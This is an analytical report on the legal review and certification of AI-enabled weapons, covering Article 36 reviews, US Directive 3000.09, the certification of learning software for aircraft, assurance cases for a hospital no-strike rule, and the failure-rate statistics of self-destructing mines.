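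A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurances or the exporter's review. Britain, for example, reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. This matters for widely exported munitions such as L-Spike weapons. If the 2019 estimate still holds, at least 22 of the 41 countries that have imported them are not known to review any weapons.

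### Software that never fires a shot

The duty also covers "means" of warfare, which are equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that targeting software qualifies if it helps people identify what to attack, even when a person makes the final decision. He counts Lavender and Gospel as means of warfare, along with Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes. Software that only maps terrain or navigates does not qualify.

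By this test, a language model that suggests buildings as targets would need a review. But the US reviews only weapons and weapon systems. The Netherlands and Switzerland review a targeting sensor as part of a missile system if it is a critical component of that system. A model that drafts target lists for many different weapons is not obviously a component of any of them, so US reviewers could decide not to review it.

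### A review step by step

Article 36 prescribes no method of review, but Buchan describes a natural order. Reviewers first check whether the article applies, then whether a specific rule bans or limits the weapon, and finally whether a general rule, such as distinction, bans or limits it. His example of an AI-enabled weapon is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages targets using pre-programmed criteria. No treaty specifically bans it, so the outcome of the review depends on the general rules.

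The reviewers first assess the weapon's normal or expected use, ignoring possible misuse. The intended use of Where's Daddy? is itself the problem, because attacking people at home endangers their families and neighbours. Buchan thinks a review should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before every such attack. The assessment of the armed vehicle depends largely on whether the army wants it to guard an empty border strip or patrol a town.

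Buchan supposes that the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. If testers showed it 600 civilians in the good conditions and it never classed one as a combatant, they could rule out an error rate of half a per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

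Suppose they also showed the vehicle 60 civilians in the bad conditions and it misclassified three. The measured error rate is 5 per cent, but a vehicle with a true rate of 10 per cent would make three or fewer errors in about one such test in seven. The reviewers therefore know much less about the conditions in which the vehicle is more dangerous, and they can either demand more tests or forbid its use in those conditions.

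Reviewers must also ask how far they can rely on good test results. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record may be "more luck than judgement". If every combatant in the tests wore a helmet, for instance, the software may have learned to recognise helmets and could mistake a construction worker for a combatant. An enemy can also change how things look so that the software mistakes, for example, a school bus for a military transport.

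Lawyers cannot assess all this alone. Buchan says they don't have to be technologists, but they must understand the weapon well enough to follow the training and the test results. He makes the technical experts responsible for convincing the lawyers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure.

Article 36 doesn't specify how much control people must have over a weapon. Some lawyers want reviewers to apply the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A reviewer could then reject a weapon because no person decides to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. Reviewers can still demand human control on practical grounds if they don't trust the software without it.

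In the last step, reviewers attach restrictions, so a review can add to the code of conduct as well as apply it. According to Buchan, reviewers may have to confine an AI-enabled weapon to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control whenever it is deployed. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, they may conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully. For the armed vehicle, he suggests giving commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in conditions where it can distinguish civilians. Other restrictions can go into the rules of engagement.

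### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense adds a separate procedure for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department rewrote it in January 2023. It also sets rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

US policy requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also highlights the requirements for testing and for people to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attack within the time and area that the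 commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for input. A runtime monitor could enforce these limits because they depend on time and position.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

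Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt.

Under these rules, a munition like the SkyStriker, whose operator designates the target, would probably be exempt from the senior review. It would probably need the review if it also had a fully autonomous mode, like the one IAI advertises on one of its products. The exemption depends on what the weapon can do, not on how often the operator uses the autonomous mode. This is sensible because an operator could switch to that mode in the middle of a battle.

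The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a new 2025 provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. Notification allows legislators to ask questions without giving them the power to stop a weapon.

The 2023 rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both assessments seem fair, because a clear procedure makes it harder to field an autonomous weapon by accident, but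 the directive does not prohibit any type of weapon that senior officials are willing to approve.

### The revision due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December, no reliable public report of a new text had appeared. The department may have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues. Without a published replacement, outsiders can judge the policy only by the 2023 version.

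The main dispute is about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive would then cover targeting models that serve many weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update of the definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the present directive has no testing protocols specific to AI. Its tests apply to any autonomous weapon, whether or not it has learned from data.

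In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require autonomous weapons to let an operator supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

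The required records could be the most useful part of the draft for investigators, who would otherwise have to reconstruct an algorithm's decision from the damage. But the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft was also far from becoming law. The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, when the act was still a bill.

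### When a retrained classifier is a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, a criterion that made more sense when a weapon stayed the same for decades. A supplier can now retrain a target classifier after the weapon is approved and install the update without changing the hardware.

Suppose reviewers approved a munition whose classifier mistook 1 per cent of civilian trucks for missile launchers, whether or not the trucks were covered with tarpaulins. The retrained version mistakes only 0.4 per cent of uncovered trucks, but 8 per cent of covered ones. In a test with 950 uncovered trucks and 50 covered ones, the old version makes about ten mistakes and the new one about eight, so the supplier reports an improvement. If half the trucks on the road were covered, as they might be during a harvest, the old version would still make about ten mistakes per 1,000 trucks, but the new one would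 make about 42.

Published answers differ on whether this update requires a new legal review. Buchan quotes the British, Australian and ICRC positions and adds his own.

| Source | What triggers a new review | The retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (2016) | Any change in the system's use or capability | Probably, since accuracy is part of capability |
| ICRC guide (2006) | A changed function, or any later modification of a reviewed weapon | Yes, if taken literally |
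| Australia (2024) | For autonomous weapons, review continues during service | Covered by the continuing review |
| Buchan (2026) | A material change | Depends on how much its behaviour changed |

In Buchan's examples, cyber-defence software needs a new review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone does not need one just because it has become lighter and uses less fuel. The retrained classifier is a harder case because its task stays the same and only its mistakes change. The retraining should probably count as a material change, since the new version is four times as dangerous to civilians during the harvest, but nobody would know this from the supplier's average.

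The US directive deals with such changes mainly through testing. If a weapon's software changes after its operational tests, including through machine learning, the directive requires further tests to ensure that the weapon's safety features still work. Those tests could reveal the problem with tarpaulins if they include enough covered trucks. But this rule doesn't by itself require a lawyer to decide whether the original restrictions are still strict enough.

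A literal reading of the ICRC guide protects civilians best in theory, but it may be impractical. If a supplier released a new version every two weeks and each review took three weeks, reviewing a year's releases would take 78 weeks. Reviewers under that pressure might start approving updates without reading the results. Buchan's test avoids this, but someone has to decide which changes are material, and the supplier has an interest in calling them minor.

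To manage this, reviewers could list in the original approval the changes that would require a new review: the software attacks a new type of target, the force uses it in a new environment, people lose some control over it, or its error rate rises in any listed condition. The last trigger would apply to the retrained classifier as long as covered trucks were among the listed conditions. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites said that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions for which a weapon was reviewed so that they can recognise when it needs another review.

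Systems that keep learning in the field are harder to review because they change without a distinct new version to examine. Reviewers could forbid learning after approval. If they allow it, they approve a system whose later behaviour nobody has tested.

A weapon may also need a new review even if nobody has altered it. Buchan says this happens when a state's legal obligations change, for example because it joins a treaty on autonomous weapons. The British wording also covers a change in use, such as moving the armed vehicle from a border strip to a town.

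### Can engineers deliver a lawful weapon?

Bruun and Goussac warned in May 2026 that when reviewers restrict a weapon to certain conditions, a state should not regard the matter as settled once the manufacturer has built in the restrictions. They support considering the law during design, because suppliers choose the training data, the level of autonomy and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. But they argue that engineers cannot ensure compliance by themselves, because a weapon with built-in restrictions can still be involved in violations if a force uses it for a purpose or in surroundings it was not designed for, or if its users do not understand its limits.

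They also doubt that companies have the expertise in humanitarian law, since the websites and recruitment pages of firms such as Anduril, Palantir, Shield AI, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin rarely mention it. This is weak evidence, because a company can employ lawyers with that expertise without advertising it. Their stronger argument is that humanitarian law applies primarily to states, so a state remains responsible for an unlawful attack even if its supplier promised that the weapon would comply.

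Engineers can prevent some violations without guaranteeing compliance. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan quotes, writes that a weapon may be permissible only with "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". Engineers could fit the armed vehicle with an interlock that disables the gun above walking speed or on a steep slope, instead of relying on the commander's checklist. If the sensors work and nothing can bypass the interlock, the vehicle will not fire in those conditions, even if the commander is tired or careless.

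The interlock wouldn't protect a man with his hands up in front of a slow-moving vehicle on a sunny day. His safety depends on the classifier and on the commander's decision to send the vehicle there. Bruun and Goussac are therefore right that design cannot make a weapon lawful in every use. A state should still ask for an interlock instead of relying on a checklist wherever sensors can measure the condition, but it should not let the supplier present that interlock as proof of distinction or proportionality.

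This suggests that a company can build the interlock and disclose its test results and chosen thresholds, but the state has to decide whether those thresholds are acceptable, because they determine how many mistaken attacks the state is prepared to risk. Bruun and Goussac add that states should turn their legal obligations into usable guidance for industry and require companies by contract to disclose legally relevant information. They also want states to be able to check suppliers' claims independently, through their own tests or a trusted third party.

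### No outside judge and no common pass mark

A government can complete an Article 36 review without outside approval. The reviewer can be a standing committee or a single defence official. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could review simple weapons, though probably not complex AI. Reviewers often belong to the same ministry that wants the weapon. Good lawyers may well resist pressure to approve it, but the procedure does not require them to be independent.

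Reviewers also have no common pass mark, so two states could look at the same 5 per cent error rate and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading Article 36. Policies on human control don't provide a number either. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sets the American wording beside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The White House memorandum ordered US agencies to draft standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough.

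States usually keep their legal reviews of weapons secret, partly because the test results would show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. The Pentagon is also secretive about the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon.

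In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The finding suggests that a written procedure is weak evidence of what happens in practice. It does not show that the legal reviews are lax, because the guidelines are separate from those reviews.

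States can reveal more about their reviews without helping an enemy. Australia has published a guide to how it reviews weapons, and France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures. A ministry could publish some of the restrictions it attaches to an approval, such as a ban on using a weapon in towns, while keeping the error rates secret. Soldiers need to know these restrictions anyway, and after an attack the public could check whether the force had followed them.

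## Certifying learning software for military aircraft

Legal reviewers have no common method for deciding whether a weapon's software is good enough, but aviation authorities have one for ordinary software. Their main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), lists the Joint Strike Fighter and the A400M transport among the military aircraft that must comply with it.

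### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would have more severe effects. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures, respectively. Level E is for software whose failure would affect neither what the aircraft can do nor the crew's workload, and the standard sets no further requirements for it. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

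Much of the work is linking requirements to code and tests. Suppose engineers develop the monitor for the hospital rule to Level A. Their main requirement is that the monitor blocks the weapon if the aim point is within 350 metres of a listed hospital, which allows 50 metres for errors. They divide this into smaller requirements, such as calculating the distance to each hospital. They then link each one to the lines of code that carry it out and to tests, for instance with aim points 349, 350 and 351 metres away. Engineers follow these links in both directions to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something unintended.

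Testers at Level A must also show that each condition in a decision affects the result. Suppose the monitor blocks the weapon if the aim point is too close to a hospital, the hospital list has expired or the munition's position is unknown. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough. In the first, no condition is true and the weapon can fire. In each of the others, only one condition is true and the monitor must block the weapon.

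DO-178C rests on the assumption that more rigorous development leaves fewer serious errors, but it contains no estimate of how often the finished software will fail. The safety record of modern airliners supports this assumption, although pilots and backup systems are partly responsible for that record.

### Why a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network that recognises hospitals in aerial images runs on ordinary code, but most of that code only multiplies and adds numbers. What the network recognises depends on millions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. Engineers cannot link a requirement such as "recognise a hospital with a damaged roof" to any particular line or parameter. For the same reason, they cannot search for code without a matching requirement to find out whether the network has learned to recognise parked ambulances instead of hospitals.

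Engineers also learn much less from testing the code. Nearly every line runs for every image, so a test with a single picture of an empty field can run almost the whole program without showing whether it recognises hospitals. Retraining the network on a few hundred new images can change parameters throughout, which can alter its results for unrelated images. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

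Researchers at the Munich university found that a network can still pass at Level D, as Capdevila Llompart reports. They treat the trained network as a very detailed requirement, which programmers then turn into code. Developers don't have to trace such detailed requirements at Level D, so the missing links break no rule. The researchers later proposed a route to Level C that adds safeguards to the system's design and uses other ways of checking the network. Levels A and B, which cover the most dangerous failures, were still unsolved in 2023.

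### Controlling the data instead of the code

As a substitute, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which means controlling and checking the data and the training as strictly as engineers normally control code. For the hospital recogniser, a team would first define the operating conditions, such as altitude, weather and types of building. It would then collect and label images that represent all these conditions, and divide them into separate sets for training the network, tuning it and measuring its final performance.

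The team would then install the network on the aircraft's computer and repeat the test, because shrinking a network to fit can change its answers. Finally, the team would confirm that it had used the right data at each stage.

The first steps can require tens of thousands of images. If the operating conditions include five altitude bands, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and six types of building, there are 360 combinations. To rule out an error rate of 2 per cent or more in each combination, by the same calculation as for the SA-22 labels, testers would need to run the network on 149 images per combination without a mistake, or 53,640 in total. They could pool the combinations and use fewer images, but then a network that fails only at dusk in the rain might pass.

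EASA published a second version of its guidance in March 2024 and a proposed third on 3 June 2026. It has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work did not include this proposal.

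The industry standard meant to supply the engineering detail is also late. A joint committee of the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on the standard, which has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2023, Capdevila Llompart expected publication by 2024. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in mid-2027.

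The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. That suits a network that recognises hospitals. The edition excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Capdevila Llompart expects systems that fly drones in formation or dodge missiles to learn this way, so some of the most important military uses will not be covered until a later edition.

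### Safe to fly, fit to fight

These civil rules do not apply to fighters or armed drones, because international and EU aviation law exempt military aircraft. Each state certifies its own. In Germany, for example, the military aviation office oversees airworthiness, while the procurement agency holds the aircraft's type certificate, which a manufacturer would hold in civil aviation. The EU's European Defence Agency coordinates common military airworthiness requirements, but states decide whether to adopt them.

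Military authorities borrow heavily from civil standards and then change them. Capdevila Llompart found that they accept somewhat more risk so that aircraft can complete their missions. She puts the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in 100 million for military aircraft and one in a billion for civil ones. If an aircraft had 100 different ways of failing catastrophically, each exactly at the threshold per flight hour, a military fleet could expect one loss in a million flight hours:

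100 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁶ = 1

A civil fleet could expect one loss in ten million.

Military authorities also separate certification, which establishes that an aircraft is safe to fly, from qualification, which establishes that it performs as the contract specifies. For example, the A400M's missile warning system uses a neural network to classify infrared images as threats, trained on recorded images with missile signals added. Authorities certified the equipment under an ordinary software standard, with no special treatment for having learned from data. The network's ability to recognise particular missiles was tested separately against the contract, after further training.

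This division leaves a gap for rules of conduct. In one of Capdevila Llompart's examples, a drone's network distinguishes trucks from missile launchers. She classes the network as not critical to safety because its mistakes do not endanger the flight. By that logic, software that might mistake a civilian truck for a missile launcher needs less rigorous development than software that might crash the drone into the truck, although either error could kill the driver.

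The US system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, counts an unintended death as a mishap, so a programme could use it to set the level of rigour by the harm a mistaken attack would cause. Otherwise the contract has to set that level, and the customer decides how many mistakes it will accept.

Capdevila Llompart tested whether the civil guidance is enough for military aircraft by applying it to a proposed camera system that helps an operator guide a refuelling boom to another aircraft. She concluded that the guidance is "necessary but not sufficient", because it doesn't cover enemies who plant false training data, images that are secret or impossible to collect, or the law of armed conflict. She proposed a NATO standard to fill these gaps, with separate treatment for general flight systems, mission systems and weapons. She analysed the refuelling system only on paper, since nobody had built or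 trained it. Refuelling also doesn't raise the hardest questions about the use of force.

In 2023, the European forum of military airworthiness authorities had not yet started work on machine learning. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) still recommended adapting EASA's guidance for military aircraft and weapons. Until someone adapts it, each programme has to agree with its own authority on what evidence a neural network requires.

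### Retraining before the next mission

A military network may also have to change much faster than an authority can certify it. The European Defence Agency gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. An aircraft's network no longer detects them, so engineers want to retrain it before the next day's mission. Repeating the whole certification would take too long, and the agency concludes that engineers and authorities need to invent new approaches.

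The authority could approve the retraining procedure in advance. It could keep a secret set of test images, including many of civilian trucks covered with branches or tarpaulins, and allow a new version only if it makes no more mistakes in any category than the approved one. The test might take minutes. But the first images of a new kind of camouflage will be scarce, so the test can show whether the network has become worse at old tasks much more reliably than it can show whether the network has mastered the new one. If the new version fails, the force can go back to the old one and treat detection of the hidden batteries as unreliable.

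Because military developers can check less in advance, the agency also expects them to depend more on runtime monitors. But a monitor cannot detect whether a pile of branches hides a launcher or a farmer's truck.

### Who certifies conduct?

Three defence organisations have gone beyond flight safety and tried to describe responsible behaviour. The table compares their schemes with ordinary aircraft certification.

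| Scheme | What it requires | Who checks | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft certification | Safe flight | The national military aviation authority | Yes, for the aircraft |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and reduction of bias | Member states, with a NATO review board | Planned, but none publicly known |
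| Britain's JSP 936 | Use of the defence ministry's ethical principles throughout an AI system's life | Officials within the ministry | No |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Nothing, as it only makes recommendations | Nobody | No |

NATO has come closest to creating a certificate. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board set out to develop a certification process for the six principles, and an industry study group collected civil standards and good practice for it. The group planned to try the method on six examples. Experts involved told Capdevila Llompart that none of these was a safety-critical airborne system. A trial on a logistics program, for instance, would show little about whether the method could work for a weapon that must distinguish soldiers from civilians.

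Lawfulness is much harder to certify than whether an aircraft keeps a set distance from a hospital. A certifier can check whether a developer consulted lawyers and recorded their advice, but this is evidence about the development process. To certify how a system behaves, NATO would have to turn the principle of lawfulness into specific requirements for that system, with test conditions and limits.

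The British defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. It makes senior officers in the ministry's organisations responsible for ensuring that AI projects follow five ethical principles. That gives an investigator someone to question if a project ignored a known risk. But the ministry both buys the systems and judges whether they comply, and an officer's approval does not show that a system meets a numerical limit on mistaken attacks. The directive also covers ethics much more fully than law, as Sari and Evans found, so compliance with it is weak evidence of lawful conduct.

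The European Defence Agency's white paper, which the agency calls "food for thought", lists 45 properties of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, robustness and meaningful human control. Experts from companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA wrote it with officials and academics. A development team would link each risk to one or more of these properties, choose measurements, and assess the risks before completing the design. Trials would then show how much risk remained.

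This method is more practical than a list of principles because the team must say what it will measure. But distinction and proportionality are not among the 45 properties. A team could measure distinction partly through accuracy if it counted mistakes about civilians separately. The paper also calls for a way to test ethical requirements, and acknowledges that many current evaluation methods lack one. The agency's network of more than 300 military test centres could run these tests if states agreed on them.

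As of late 2026, no publicly known scheme certifies that a military system obeys its code of conduct. Certifying that a system obeys one narrow, measurable rule is more realistic.

### An assurance case for the hospital rule

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. Britain has long required one type, the safety case, for its military aircraft. A certifier could use the same kind of argument to see what a loitering munition's rule against striking hospitals depends on.

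The top claim might be that, for the next 24 hours, the munition will not strike within 300 metres of a working hospital in this area unless two authorised officers have recorded that the hospital has lost its legal protection. It holds if all four sub-claims in the table hold. The last column gives an invented probability that each sub-claim fails during an attack that would otherwise hit a protected area.

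| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map data: the list contains every working hospital, placed to within 15 metres | Comparison with an aid organisation's list and recent aerial images | New, small or unmarked clinics | 2.5% |
| Navigation: the estimated aim point is right to within 10 metres, and the munition lands within 25 metres of where it was aimed | Flight trials, some with jamming and false signals | The enemy uses a method the trials left out | 0.1% |
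| Monitor: the munition cannot attack an aim point within 350 metres of a listed hospital | A mathematical proof, Level A tests and tests of the firing circuit | The munition runs a different version of the software | 0.001% |
| Operator override: an exception requires two officers and a hospital that has lost its protection | Attempts to bypass the lock, and exercises in which officers judge difficult cases | Both officers rely on the same false report | 0.5% |

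The figure for map data illustrates how an engineer might estimate something nobody can observe directly, the number of hospitals missing from every list. Suppose the military list has 180 hospitals, the aid organisation's has 150, and 135 are on both. The military list therefore contains 90 per cent of the hospitals that the aid organisation knows about. If the two lists are independent, it should also contain about 90 per cent of all hospitals, which gives a total of:

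180 × 150 / 135 = 200

Together, the lists contain 195 different hospitals, so about five of the 200, or 2.5 per cent, are still missing. The true share is probably higher, because both lists are likely to miss the same places, such as a clinic that opened last week in a school basement.

The four failure probabilities add up to about 3.1 per cent, which is an upper limit on the chance that the protection fails in such an attack, provided that the estimates are right and nobody has forgotten a sub-claim. Map data accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Making the monitor ten times more reliable would lower the total by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, while finding two of the five missing hospitals would lower it by one percentage point. Yet engineers have better methods for the monitor than for any other part, and it could easily take up most of the budget.

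The list also becomes less accurate with age. If two new hospitals opened each week, a four-week-old list would miss 13 of 208 hospitals, or about 6 per cent. The certificate should therefore set a maximum age for the list, and the monitor can block an attack when the list is older than that.

With real figures, a different sub-claim might be the weakest. The no-strike list at Kunduz, for example, correctly included the hospital, and if an enemy were sending false navigation signals, the second sub-claim might be the weakest.

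### Looking for reasons to say no

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a list of hospitals is complete, for example, will probably check the hospitals on it. Asking the engineer to prove the list incomplete would instead prompt a search for missing sites, such as a clinic in a school basement.

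The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft but had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades.

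Leveson recommends starting from the ways a system could cause harm and trying to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases" to remind authors of their purpose. Some engineers now write down each doubt beside the claim it calls into question and keep it open until evidence resolves it. In the hospital case, the possibility of an unmarked clinic would remain an open doubt until someone had searched for such clinics on the ground or in recent images.

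A certifier can also set the pass mark before seeing the evidence. Suppose it decided in advance that no more than 1 per cent of hospitals may be missing from the list. The hospital case, with 2.5 per cent missing, would then fail, and the force would have to find more of the missing hospitals or keep the munition away from towns. If the certifier chose the limit after seeing that figure, with an operation waiting, it might be tempted to choose 3 per cent so that the case would pass.

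Independent reviewers help only if they look for faults. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had failed to do that job properly. A certifier could require reviewers to record each attempt to disprove a claim, including the unsuccessful ones. For the hospital list, that record would show which districts reviewers had searched, and a district that nobody had searched could stay closed to the munition.

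## Self-destructing mines and bomblets: certified failure rates against field results

No treaty limits how often a military AI system may break its code of conduct, so a certifier has to choose a pass mark. For landmines, states have agreed on numbers. Armies can drop mines from aircraft or fire them in artillery shells, and such mines may kill farmers long after the war. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, therefore requires these "remotely delivered" anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves. Under its technical annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

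The rule has been in force since December 1998, and the treaty had 107 parties in 2025, according to the United Nations' status page, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless soldiers fence, mark and guard the minefield and clear it before they leave. The treaty thus lets an army rely on either built-in compliance or soldiers' discipline for these mines, but requires built-in compliance for scattered mines, which nobody can reliably fence.

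### A timer and a battery

The first number concerns self-destruction, in which an automatic mechanism, such as a timer, blows up the mine. The second also depends on self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as a battery in the treaty's example, runs out permanently. Once the battery is flat, a mine with an electrical fuze can no longer detonate when someone steps on it. Self-deactivation is a good backup because it doesn't require any part to work at the right moment.

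If 10 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup may fail in at most one in 100 of those:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The backup must meet that 1 per cent limit among the mines whose timers have failed, and these mines may differ from the rest. A shared battery can help because, if it runs out early, the timer never fires but the mine is disabled too.

The treaty counts only "activated" mines that still "function as a mine". It leaves out mines that never armed and mines with flat batteries, although both still contain explosives and someone has to remove them.

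The protocol doesn't prescribe a test or appoint an outside inspector. States file annual reports, which can cover their steps to meet the technical requirements, and they consult each other if problems arise. They could also postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years.

### How many trials a number needs

Suppose a state wants to prove that its mines meet the limit of one in 1,000. If each mine fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that chance may be at most 5 per cent, which requires:

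*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 149 labels for the SA-22 came from the same formula.

Any failure during the test makes the required sample larger. The first two rows of this table use figures from *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster bomblet.

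| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |

A weapon's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A mine with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000.

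Testing the two mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials. Twenty-nine trials without a failure are enough to show that the timer fails less than 10 per cent of the time, and 299 that the backup fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If the two mechanisms fail independently, these 328 trials support the limit of one in 1,000, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. Without that assumption, testing would take more than 2,600 additional trials.

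### Mines in Kuwait

The United States used self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. *Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, from the US watchdog group POGO, summarises what Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found about them. The reported dud rate of 0.01 per cent implied about 12 duds among 118,000 mines, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait found 1,977.

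These figures are disputed. The Department of Defense replied that the auditors' draft contained factual inaccuracies, but POGO notes that the department gave the auditors no alternative figures. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) describes the effect of the mines as "unknown" in a heading. The Kuwait count is a reason to distrust the 0.01 per cent figure, but it doesn't provide a reliable rate to use instead. The evidence on the M85 is much better.

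### A bomblet with a second fuze

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain on the ground. Israel Military Industries (IMI) developed the M85 bomblet to reduce the number of these duds. It weighs 292 grams, and the artillery shells that carried it in Lebanon held 49 each.

As the bomblet falls, a ribbon drags in the air and unscrews the firing pin. This frees a slide, which moves the detonator under the pin. The slide's movement arms the bomblet and lights a delay fuse that burns for 15 seconds. On impact, the pin should strike the detonator. If the bomblet doesn't explode, the delay fuse should set off the detonator, normally five to seven seconds after landing.

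This backup is not fully independent, because both fuzes need the same detonator and neither can work if the slide sticks. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either fuze became operative.

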